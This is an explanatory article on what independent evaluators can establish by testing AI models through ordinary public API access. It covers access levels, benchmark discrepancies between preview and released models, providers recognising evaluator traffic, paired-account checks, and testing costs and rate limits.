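# What independent AI evaluation through ordinary public API access can establish

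## Testing an AI model as an ordinary customer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep most of them on their own computers and sell access to them. Most people use these models through a chat window. Software firms more often use the application programming interface (API), a paid service that lets a customer's program send text to a model and receive the reply.

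An independent evaluator measures what a model can do, or how it behaves, without working for the company that made it. They can open an ordinary customer account, send a few thousand test questions through the public API and score the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders assess the leading AI companies and found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, while a few get earlier or deeper access.

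Product-testing magazines also buy what they test, and this doesn't make their verdicts less credible. But someone who buys access to a model through an API can reach only some parts of the product, and how much they can learn depends on which parts those are.

### One request, from prompt to bill

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's models, gives safe answers about mixing medicines. Her program sends a request to a web address shared by many Anthropic models, and the request specifies which one should answer. For an evaluator, an endpoint is one named model as one company serves it. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for this API, lists three things every request must contain: the model's name, the conversation so far, and a maximum answer length in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which models process text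 and companies charge for it.

By default, the API does not carry context over from one request to the next, so the customer's program resends the whole conversation each time. The evaluator can therefore write the model's earlier turns as well as her own, and see how the model continues from words it never produced. She can also add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions such as "you are a pharmacist's assistant". In OpenAI's API, these instructions take precedence over whatever the user types, according to the company's *Create a model response*.

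Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting lets the customer choose how much. Claude Opus 5 has five levels of effort, from low to max, and Anthropic's *migration guide* recommends trying the highest where ability matters more than cost. An evaluator who keeps the default may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

Temperature, where a model still accepts it, controls how random the output is. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. At T = 1, the scores are used without rescaling. As T falls towards 0, the top-scoring token gets nearly all of the probability, so a repeated question tends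 to get the same answer.

That is roughly where the customer's control ends. The provider holds the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that define the model. It also chooses the hardware the model runs on and the numerical precision it runs at. It may add instructions, pass the request or the answer through a safety classifier (a separate system that can block or redirect it), or route the request to one of several models. An ordinary customer sees none of this directly. Brundage and colleagues list system prompts, routing policies and monitoring tools among the things an auditor might ask a company to open up.

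The reply contains the text, the name of a model, a count of the tokens used, and the reason the text stopped, which can be a refusal. A customer can ask Anthropic in advance to retry declined requests on a substitute model. If she does, the answer she scores may not come from the model she set out to test.

The bill depends on the number of tokens. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5. A question of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 2.25 cents, so a thousand such questions cost $22.50, and repeating the whole test ten times costs $225. Reasoning can raise the cost considerably. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens towards the output limit along with the visible answer, but the copy of the reasoning it returns is encrypted, so the evaluator can see how long the reasoning was but can't read it.

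### Four kinds of access

Evaluators classify access by how much of the system it exposes. The usual terms come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added the category in the last row of this table.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | How often does the model answer these 500 medical questions wrongly? |
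| Gray-box | Some internal information too, such as log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token) | When the model answered wrongly, how much probability did it give to the right answer? |
| White-box | The whole model: its weights, the values it computes while processing a text, and the ability to retrain it | Does a little retraining bring out a dangerous skill that the model does not normally show? |
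| Outside-the-box | Information about the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results | Did the training data contain the test questions? |

Each of the first three types of access includes any listed above it in the table. Outside-the-box access is independent of them, since an evaluator could have a model's full documentation and no way to query it, or the reverse.

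The categories in the table are not sharply separated. Any OpenAI customer can request log-probabilities with an answer, which is a limited form of gray-box access. Definitions also vary. Casper and colleagues treat the ability to retrain a model as white-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues classify custom retraining as outside-the-box. Published results are easier to interpret when evaluators state what they were able to do, whatever label they use for their access.

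Purchased access is black-box access with a few extras. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, argues that auditors should have at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and because queries are easy to repeat. That argument is hard to dispute, but the paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which seems too strong. The results show what one endpoint returned on certain days under certain settings. They don't establish whether other customers got the same thing, a concern product testers have had for decades.

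### Why product testers buy in shops

Stiftung Warentest, Germany's best-known product tester, buys its samples anonymously in shops and commissions independent laboratories to test them. Consumer Reports, its American counterpart, pays full retail price where consumers shop and accepts no samples from manufacturers. It buys some goods, such as house paint and food, in several parts of the country because they can vary with climate or region.

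A maker who supplies the sample can pick the best one it has produced or build a better one for the test. The tester would then publish an accurate measurement of something no reader can buy. Buying the item from a shop prevents this because the maker can't choose or prepare the particular item being tested.

Buying a product in a shop does not protect a test if the manufacturer has temporarily altered the version on the shelves. The Local's *Firms 'tweak formulas temporarily for ratings'* (2012) reported that companies had changed their recipes for Stiftung Warentest's tests and changed them back afterwards. To do this, the companies needed advance notice, which Stiftung Warentest had been giving them. It responded by making its announcements less specific, for instance by announcing a test of juices without naming the kind of juice. The German federation of consumer organisations also wanted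 more frequent tests and random sampling.

The shop method combines an anonymous purchase with a test that the maker cannot anticipate. An API customer can attempt both, and anonymous accounts are one way to try the first. But the customer lacks several things that a product tester can rely on.

### Where the comparison fails

An API customer who gets a refusal can't tell from it whether it came from the model or from a filter in front of the model. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access gives no way to study such filters separately from the rest of the system. Models with published weights are an exception. An evaluator can download one, run it on her own machines and examine it as closely as she likes, although a company that sells access to the same model may be running a slightly different version.

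The laboratory can also keep the machine and test it again if the manufacturer disputes the verdict two years later. An API model is available only until the seller retires it. Anthropic set the end of life for one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 30 November 2026, fourteen months after the date in its name (29 September 2025). After that, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it.

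The product can change while it is still on sale. Some changes are announced in advance. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 30 October 2026 give a month's warning that a faster way of running Claude Opus 4.8 will be removed. Other changes are easy to miss. OpenRouter resells access to many developers' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting without returning an error. An evaluator who reuses an old script with temperature set to 0 may therefore never learn that the setting had no effect.

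Brundage and colleagues report that providers under heavy load have swapped in weaker models, or quantized ones (copies with less precise numbers, which are cheaper to run), without telling customers. They also describe updates in the middle of a test that invalidated the earlier results. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, and they relied on their own experience where they found no published source. Their account is therefore good evidence that such changes happen, but it doesn't reliably show how often. They add that outsiders have a limited ability to tell when a model has changed, so the rate may be hard to establish from outside the companies.

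A developer receives every test question sent through its API, whereas a shop doesn't see how a customer tests a product at home. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases could change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Test results can also become misleading unintentionally. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, that model may do well on them because it has memorized the answers. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data, even when evaluators have special arrangements and presumably more bargaining power than an ordinary customer.

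Finally, the seller can stop the test, whereas a washing machine manufacturer cannot stop a magazine from testing a machine it already has. Anthropic has a specific error message for organisations it has disabled for "trust and safety reasons", sometimes with a link to appeal. It also caps monthly spending and limits how fast a customer's usage can grow, so a large test can stall even if nobody has objected to it.

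A better comparison might be with Stiftung Warentest's tests of services. It has investigated about 2,800 of them, using trained mystery shoppers who pose as normal customers. A mystery shopper at a bank cannot inspect its internal workings, and the advice at the counter may differ next week. Their reports are still useful, provided that readers take them as accounts of what a customer received on particular dates. Much the same is true of tests through an API.

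### Buyers and invited testers

Those who test models as customers include companies that publish benchmark rankings, academic researchers, journalists checking a developer's claim, nonprofit evaluators, and businesses choosing which model to adopt. Brundage and colleagues want formal audits with much deeper access and leave this kind of testing out of their proposal, but they call it important and note that it is easier to scale than anything that depends on confidential information.

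Companies invite a much smaller group to test models before release. The main examples are two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no such arrangement that went beyond tests through an API, some unpublished documents, a view of the model's reasoning, versions of the model with few safety measures, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company. That is still much more than a customer gets. For example, a version with few safety measures lets a tester find out what the model can do when refusals don't get in the way.

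Invited testers can also find problems earlier. The two government bodies found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, whereas a customer can find them only once the public is exposed to them. But invited testers depend on the developer, which decides whether to grant access, rarely gives it more than a few weeks before launch, and can influence what they examine and publish. Brundage and colleagues describe confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, and an implicit pressure on evaluators to be lenient with a company whose next model they hope to see. A paying customer faces less of this pressure and can test the version the public received after launch.

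Some questions are better tested from an ordinary customer's account. Suppose a developer claims to catch people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them across several accounts. A specially approved account is poorly suited to checking this claim because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, special treatment undermines tests of platform-wide controls. The tester needs ordinary accounts and may also have to break the terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbor, a promise of protection for researchers who do this in good faith.

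## Choosing which product to test and which claim to check

An evaluator first has to decide which product to test, because one model name often covers several. OpenAI (2025) released its reasoning model o3 both in ChatGPT and through its API. While both versions were available, a published score for "o3" could have described either one. OpenAI has since removed o3 from ChatGPT and plans to shut it down in the API too.

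### Several products under one name

A model's name can refer to any of these:

- The developer's API, where the customer's own program supplies the instructions and tools.
- The chat app, where the company adds its own instructions, tools such as web search, a memory of earlier conversations, and sometimes a router that picks which model answers.
- A cloud reseller. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other developers' models through their cloud services, and may add filters or adopt new versions on their own schedule.
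- Another host. Any company with the hardware can serve a model whose weights are public, and hosts can differ in numerical precision, length limits and reliability.
- A snapshot, which is a dated version that the developer means to keep fixed, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16.
- An alias, which is a name that the developer may point at a newer version next month.

The right choice depends on who will use the result. A hospital building its own software on the API needs a test of the API, preferably of the snapshot it will use, while patients who type questions into the app need a test of the app. Testing an alias is reasonable if the question is what customers get by default, but the evaluator then has to record the test dates.

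A result carries over from one product to another only if the parts that produced it are the same in both. Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example finds that Claude Opus 5, queried through the API without tools, gets a drug interaction wrong. In the chat app, the same model might look up the interaction and get it right, or a router might pass the question to a smaller model that does worse. Results on factual recall are likely to carry over better than results on refusals, because refusals can depend heavily on the company's instructions and filters.

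LMSYS (2024), the group that started a popular ranking of chat models, similarly distinguished in its rules between models with open weights, models with a public API, and services such as Google's Bard chatbot or GPT-4 with web browsing. Apps can also change while keeping the same name. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-4o had received another update inside ChatGPT. Results from testing a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API might not describe the updated app.

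Evaluators can sometimes check whether two sources of a model match before they rely on one. The notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, describe such a check. For data security, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with public weights, through the hosting company Fireworks instead of the developer's API. The model had done equally well on both in public benchmarks. That is good evidence for using Fireworks to test mathematics, but it doesn't show whether the two services refuse the same requests.

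Fireworks also returned errors so often that Epoch AI tested only a random sample of 100 problems, retrying each one until it completed, and the smaller sample made the score less precise. Errors can also lower a score. When Epoch AI tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of 290 problems still failed after at least ten retries, and it marked them as wrong. These were seven per cent of the problems, and the model scored only 10%, so the failures could have lowered its score considerably. A later run did not have this problem.

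### Six kinds of claim

A developer's statement that its model "handles questions about medicines safely" could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. The table separates six kinds of claim that an evaluator might make or check.

| Claim | Example | What it needs | Is purchased access enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A behaviour occurs | The model recommended a dangerous combination of medicines | One saved exchange, with the full request and settings | Yes |
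| How often it occurs | It does so on 4% of these 500 questions | A fixed set of questions, repeated runs and a scoring rule | Yes, for those questions |
| One product beats another | Model A makes fewer such errors than model B | The same questions and scoring, with comparable settings | Yes, for the versions and settings tested |
| A product changed | It made more errors in June than in March | Matching measurements before and after | Yes, if someone measured it before |
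| A behaviour never occurs | It never recommends a dangerous combination | Evidence that covers every possible request | No, but one counterexample refutes the claim |
| Why it occurs | A filter removed the warning from the answer | A way to inspect or alter one part at a time | Only where the cause lies in something the customer controls |

The first claim is the easiest to support, but it can still mislead. An evaluator could write the model's earlier turns herself and lead it to an answer that an ordinary user would never see. If she publishes the whole exchange, readers can judge how contrived it was. They can also buy the same access and try the exchange themselves while the model is still available.

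Any rate an evaluator measures depends on the questions she asks. If the model errs on 4% of the questions she wrote, it doesn't follow that 4% of patients get a wrong answer, because patients ask different questions, which the provider can see and she can't. She can make her questions more realistic, for example by collecting them from pharmacists, but the rate will still apply only to the questions she collected.

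Evaluators who compare models must decide what counts as equal treatment. One company's "high" reasoning setting may not use as much computation as another's. A common token limit can penalise a model that reasons at greater length, even though it looks fairer. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its token limit per problem tenfold because models were increasingly running out, but it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Comparing one of these with an older model that it didn't rerun would therefore mix differences in quality with differences in token limits.

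An evaluator who claims that a product changed must also show that her test stayed the same. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its own grader and gave GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 credit on one problem, although their answers had not changed. Nobody can take the first measurement once the old version is no longer available, so it makes sense to save results well before anyone suspects a change.

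No number of clean answers can prove that a behaviour never occurs. If a model gives 1,000 safe answers to randomly chosen questions of one kind, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day if users ask a million such questions daily. People who deliberately look for a weakness may do far more damage than random testing suggests. But purchased access is very useful for refuting a claim of "never", because one reproducible failure is enough.

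Claims about why a product makes an error are the hardest to check. The evaluator can change one detail of her request, such as the patient's age, and see whether the error disappears over repeated runs. This experiment can show that the detail affects the answer, but not whether the error comes from the training data, the weights or a filter, because she can't change those.

The evaluator also needs a dated copy of the claim, because companies revise their claims. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) tracked the scores that OpenAI published when it launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. At 2:23 p.m., OpenAI listed a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 87.8% on one test. By 5:17 p.m. the score was 78%, and within days it had gone back up to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and the final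 version are normal, but these changes came after publication.

In three well-known cases, the version that the public received scored well below the one that the developer had presented first.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Most people find them easy, but AI models did badly on them for years. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles in December 2024, four months before the model's release, and reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It ran the preview at two levels of computation that OpenAI chose. The preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the computation.

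Nobody could buy this preview, so its price can only be estimated. ARC Prize now puts the two configurations at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, based on the prices of a later model, o3-pro. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the successor benchmark, estimated $200 and $20,000.

In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the released o3 on the same kind of unpublished puzzles. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 solved 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, o3 returned no answer for 7 of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well below the preview's lower score.

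At the high setting, however, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30. A complete run could have scored anywhere from roughly 30% to 93%, depending on the other 63. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard, partly because the answers that came back sooner were more often correct. A later comparison table on Epoch AI's *o3-pro* page lists the released o3 at 61%, still below the preview's score.

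The retest showed that the product on sale, at the low and medium settings, solved far fewer puzzles than the preview. It couldn't show why, because the two models differed in several ways. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and that customers could not get the preview's level of computation. OpenAI had also adapted the released model for chat and other products, and added the ability to read images. It had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but said it had not directly trained the released model on ARC-AGI.

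All of these changed at once, so we can't tell from the two scores how much each one mattered. A customer with a large budget could have run the released model many times per puzzle and combined the answers, which would have tested part of the explanation about computation, but testing the rest required the preview.

### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI also announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Epoch AI tested the public model after its release and got about 10%. Chance alone can't plausibly explain a gap this wide.

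But the two tests differed in more than the model. OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's test, suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful harness (the software around the model) or more computation. It had given much the same explanation for an earlier gap between its score and OpenAI's for o3-mini, a smaller model, and had added that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

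OpenAI's explanation fits part of this. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in December that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computation per question. Gülen also notes that OpenAI published a lower figure alongside the high score, which roughly matched Epoch AI's result. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, later said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

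So Epoch AI's test showed how the released model performed on Epoch AI's problems with Epoch AI's harness, but it didn't show that OpenAI's 25% was false. Still, that figure seems to have been a poor guide to what a customer would get. The comparison between models within Epoch AI's test is easier to interpret, because the problems and harness were the same. In that comparison, o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day as o3, did better than o3. It scored between 15% and 19% in the results Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

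A further complication is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which it owns, and had access to all but a holdout set of 50. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, a verbal agreement barred the company from training on them. An outsider can't verify from a model's answers alone that OpenAI complied. An ordinary customer also couldn't have repeated the test, because Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private.

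### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, which grew out of the LMSYS ranking, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A model with a 20-point lead is expected to win about 53% of comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

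When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, as reproduced by Willison, cited an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The downloadable model was a different version. LMArena then added that model, and The Decoder (2025) found it in 32nd place on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that the rating differences between many models were marginal, so a drop in rank can exaggerate the drop in quality.

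According to AiNews, a Meta spokesperson said that the experimental version was one of several variants the company had tried, and that it was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. In an 8 April statement quoted by Willison, LMArena had already said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

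This is the clearest of the three cases, because the method of comparison stayed the same and the two results were only days apart. The difference between the models is by far the most likely reason for the gap. The votes can't show which changes led people to prefer the experimental version, or whether that version was also more accurate. They also don't show that the released model was poor at everything. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

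### What leaderboards do in 2026

LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the policy it updated on 30 April 2026, Arena still accepts models before release, but the developer must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena marks the score as preliminary until the release. If the model isn't public within two weeks of the score's publication, or if the public version differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer must also provide access for at least 30 days.

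These rules would have caught the Maverick substitution if Arena had noticed it, but they rely partly on the developer's word. They also allow developers to select among variants by score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirmed that developers could submit as many private variants as they liked, capacity permitting. If a company tests ten equally good variants and releases the one that scored best, that score is probably a little too high because of luck. Fresh votes on the released version would correct the error.

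Epoch AI publishes the prompt, the token limits and a log of changes for its mathematics benchmark. In June 2026 it addressed errors in 42% of the problems and put the results in a new version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, while keeping the old one online. Readers can therefore see that two scores for the same model may come from different versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's tables also list a model version ID separately from the display name, so "GLM-5.2" appears alongside the more specific "glm-5.2_max".

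ARC Prize's recent results can also depend on the software around the model. According to Fortune, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the organization's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, with a particularly powerful setup. A customer who tests the same model with a simpler setup may not get the same score.

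## Buying access without special treatment

Buying access protects a test from special treatment only if the provider can't identify the evaluator, or treats her like any other customer when it does. An anonymous buyer in a shop gets the same washing machine as the next customer, but a model provider handles each request separately and knows a good deal about who sent it.

### How a provider could recognise an evaluator

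The most obvious clue to an evaluator's identity is her account, which usually includes a name, an email address and a payment card. Each request carries a key, a secret string that shows which account to bill. The network address may also belong to a university or a well-known testing company. Even if the evaluator hides all of this, her questions may give her away. A provider could download a public benchmark and search incoming requests for its wording. It could also recognise a private question it had already received from a known account.

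Traffic patterns can also help providers identify an evaluator, since few ordinary customers ask the same 500 questions ten times each. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models and the services that host them, publishes its speed-test method in *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The tests run every six hours from a single Google Cloud region, and the single-request tests use prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens. These details help readers judge the results, but providers can also use them to recognise the tests. Stiftung Warentest dealt with a similar problem by making its announcements vaguer. Artificial Analysis relies on extra accounts that don't carry its name.

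Providers already sort their traffic for reasons other than improving their benchmark scores. *Free tokens for sale*, a blog post by Okta, which sells identity-checking software, reports that Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, though Anthropic plans to remove it. Anthropic also weakened Claude Fable 5's output for users it detected doing research on language models, and became open about this only after a backlash. The second case shows that a provider can single out a group of customers and give them a different product without their knowledge.

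### What the provider could change

A provider could make the service faster for an evaluator without necessarily affecting the answers. It could send the evaluator's requests to idle hardware, move them to the front of the queue, or process them in smaller batches. A chip normally works on many customers' requests at once to save money, but each request finishes sooner when fewer share the chip.

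Other changes would affect the answers. The provider could run the model at higher numerical precision for the evaluator, serve her a better version under the same name, or apply a stricter filter during a safety test. A ranking of speeds might not reveal these changes, so an evaluator has to compare whatever she intends to report.

Providers sometimes offer better treatment openly and legitimately. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes capacity that enterprise customers can buy in advance and use even at peak demand. An evaluator could test that service, as long as she didn't present its speed as what ordinary customers get. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, security and life-science teams can apply for adjusted safeguards. If the evaluator's organisation has this approval, her account may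 get fewer refusals than an ordinary customer's.

### Testing from two accounts

Artificial Analysis uses anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and keys it received specifically for benchmarking. When its main tests don't use an anonymous account, it registers a separate one and sends the same requests to the same endpoint from both. If the results differ materially, it investigates before drawing conclusions.

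A difference between two accounts needs investigating because it can arise without special treatment. Demand may have risen between the two tests, or the requests may have gone to different regions. By default, Anthropic can process a request anywhere, and customers pay 10% more to keep it in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The evaluator should therefore use the same settings on both accounts and alternate between them, sending each pair of requests at nearly the same time. Suppose the known account gets 120 tokens a second and the anonymous one gets 80. A single result like this means little, but if the gap appears at every hour for a week, busy periods are no longer a good explanation.

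Comparing answers takes more work, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The evaluator of medical advice would have to compare error rates over many questions, using the kind of statistical test described in "Checking which model is answering".

Sending identical requests from both accounts can also miss special treatment. If the provider recognises a question from the known account, it can recognise the same question from the anonymous one and treat both accounts specially, so the results would match. Sending the anonymous requests first would help, but only until the evaluator reuses the questions. She could instead divide a large set of questions at random between the accounts, so that no question appears in both. She would then need more questions to detect a difference of a given size, because one half might happen to be harder. Artificial Analysis draws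 each run's prompts from a large and varied set, which makes them harder to anticipate.

### Rules for providers

Artificial Analysis has also written "Integrity Terms" for the providers it lists. Providers must not identify its traffic by account, key, network address, request contents or traffic pattern and serve it differently. They must not move it to hardware, queues or regions that aren't generally available, process it in unusually small batches, or serve a different model, precision or context length (the amount of text the model can handle at once) from the one they advertise. They may offer features that every developer can get on equivalent terms.

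A provider must confirm the model version, precision and context length behind its endpoint if asked. Artificial Analysis can't verify these directly, so it relies on the provider's honesty for this information.

If Artificial Analysis detects or reasonably suspects special treatment, it may withhold or remove the measurements, or measure again from an ordinary account and publish those results. It may also remove the endpoint from its rankings, suspend the provider from all rankings, or announce what the provider did.

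These sanctions could matter a lot to a small hosting company that finds customers through the rankings. They are probably weaker against a leading developer, because a ranking without its models would be less useful to readers. The terms also have no force of law. Providers acknowledge them by submitting an endpoint, so a company that has never submitted one hasn't agreed to them, although Artificial Analysis can still delist it.

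Artificial Analysis doesn't name any provider that has broken the terms. There may be none, but its checks could also have missed violations, and it doesn't promise to publish those it finds. The lack of named violators is therefore weak evidence that providers comply.

Artificial Analysis sells services to the industry it measures, and its methodology doesn't identify its paying customers, so readers can't tell from it whether a ranked provider is also a client. The article *Benchmarking Costs Climb* discloses that the AI researcher Andrew Ng is an investor in the company. Even so, the procedure is useful to other evaluators, who can copy the paired accounts without relying on Artificial Analysis.

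### Identity checks and regional limits

Opening an anonymous account has become harder. In April 2025, Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that OpenAI would ask organisations for a government-issued ID before letting them use some advanced models. OpenAI said the aim was to reduce unsafe use. According to Okta, Anthropic said a year later that it would check some new accounts with an ID and a live selfie.

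OpenAI's current rules make paired accounts harder to set up. Under its *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organisation, and repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. Approval of one organisation doesn't necessarily carry over to another. If a model requires verification, an evaluator who has already verified her main account needs a colleague with a separate ID to verify the second. The provider will then know the colleague's name, so the second account is anonymous only in that nothing obvious connects it to the evaluator. The section "Usage rules, account suspensions and legal risk" discusses whether the provider's terms permit this arrangement.

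An evaluator's location can also rule out a test, because OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories. Okta describes a grey market of Chinese-language "relay" services that resell access to models. These would be a poor choice for an evaluator. The reseller could swap the model or alter the answers, so she would be testing the reseller's service rather than the provider's.

Sometimes everyone loses access to a model. In 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for all users after the US government restricted its export, and later restored access. An evaluator halfway through a test would have had to wait, then check that the restored model was the same one.

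### What a test costs and how long it takes

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 500 tasks, ten times each, and the answers average 20,000 tokens, most of them reasoning. The 5,000 answers would total 100 million output tokens. At $50 per million tokens, they would cost $5,000. At a limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute, they would take at least four hours and ten minutes.

Prices and limits vary considerably between models. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a test with 5,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each and 100 million output tokens in total would cost $5,100, including $100 for input. The same test would cost $2,040 on Claude Opus 5.5, which charges $4 for input and $20 for output. Prices can also change between planning a test and running it. Google Cloud lists Gemini 4 Argon at half price until 30 November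 2026, so the test would cost $1,020 that day and $2,040 the next.

Older figures show how much reasoning adds to the cost of evaluation. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to run o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on seven benchmarks. Running GPT-4o, which doesn't write out intermediate reasoning, on the same benchmarks cost $109, mainly because it produced about 5.5 million tokens while o1 produced more than 44 million. The article warns that fewer laboratories will be able to check developers' results as these costs rise.

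A new customer may also face a monthly spending cap. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three standard tiers, and the table shows how each applies to the $2,040 test of Claude Opus 5.5.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Output tokens per minute | Minimum running time | Calendar months needed under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 400,000 | 250 minutes | 5 |
| Build | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 minutes | 3 |
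| Scale | $200,000 | 2,000,000 | 50 minutes | 1 |

An evaluator who stayed on the Start tier would thus need only about four hours of running time but would have to spread it over five months, and the model might change in that time. She can ask for a higher tier, and Anthropic moves customers up automatically as they build a history. But a new organisation may begin on an "Evaluation tier" with limits below any in the table. The limits also depend on the model. Claude Fable 5.1 costs as much as GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic allows only 100,000 output tokens a minute for it on the Start tier, so the test would need nearly 17 hours of running time.

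OpenAI's tiers are easier to move up. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer who has bought $500 of credit in total moves automatically to the highest of the three paid tiers, which allows $200,000 of usage a month. The evaluator needs more credit than that for the test anyway. According to Google's *Rate limits*, a customer reaches the top tier of the Gemini API only after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days from the first payment. The middle tier has a cap of $2,000 and may also limit spending to $50 in any ten minutes, so a $2,000 test would take at least 400 minutes. These rules favour the established account over the anonymous one, which is another reason to open the second account well before the test. Extra keys don't help, because all three companies apply their limits to an organisation or project.

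How a provider counts tokens also affects how long an evaluation takes. Anthropic counts only the tokens that the model produces. OpenAI counts each request at the maximum answer length the customer sets, or at its estimate from the text of the request if that is larger. If the evaluator allows GPT-6 Astra its full 128,000 tokens per answer, the middle tier's limit of four million tokens a minute lets her start only about 31 requests a minute, so 5,000 requests take 160 minutes. A lower maximum allows more requests a minute but may cut off the longest answers, which probably belong to the hardest tasks.

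OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for batch jobs, so a customer who can wait for the answers can submit the whole test that way. This cuts the cost of testing GPT-6 Astra from $5,100 to $2,550. As a precaution, she should report that she used the batch service and send a few of the same requests through the ordinary one. Instead of repeating the whole test from a second, anonymous account, she could repeat a random tenth of the tasks for about $510 at the standard price.

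The evaluator's program also has to separate account failures from model failures. When a customer reaches the monthly cap, Anthropic returns the same general error type as when the customer sends requests too quickly, with a more specific code inside the message. A program that ignores the code may keep retrying, give up, and mark the unanswered questions wrong. Artificial Analysis excludes failures such as exhausted credits but counts server errors and timeouts against the endpoint.

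### Who sees the test questions

The provider receives every question, so a private test set is exposed from its first use. The first result may still be sound, but the provider may train its next model on the questions.

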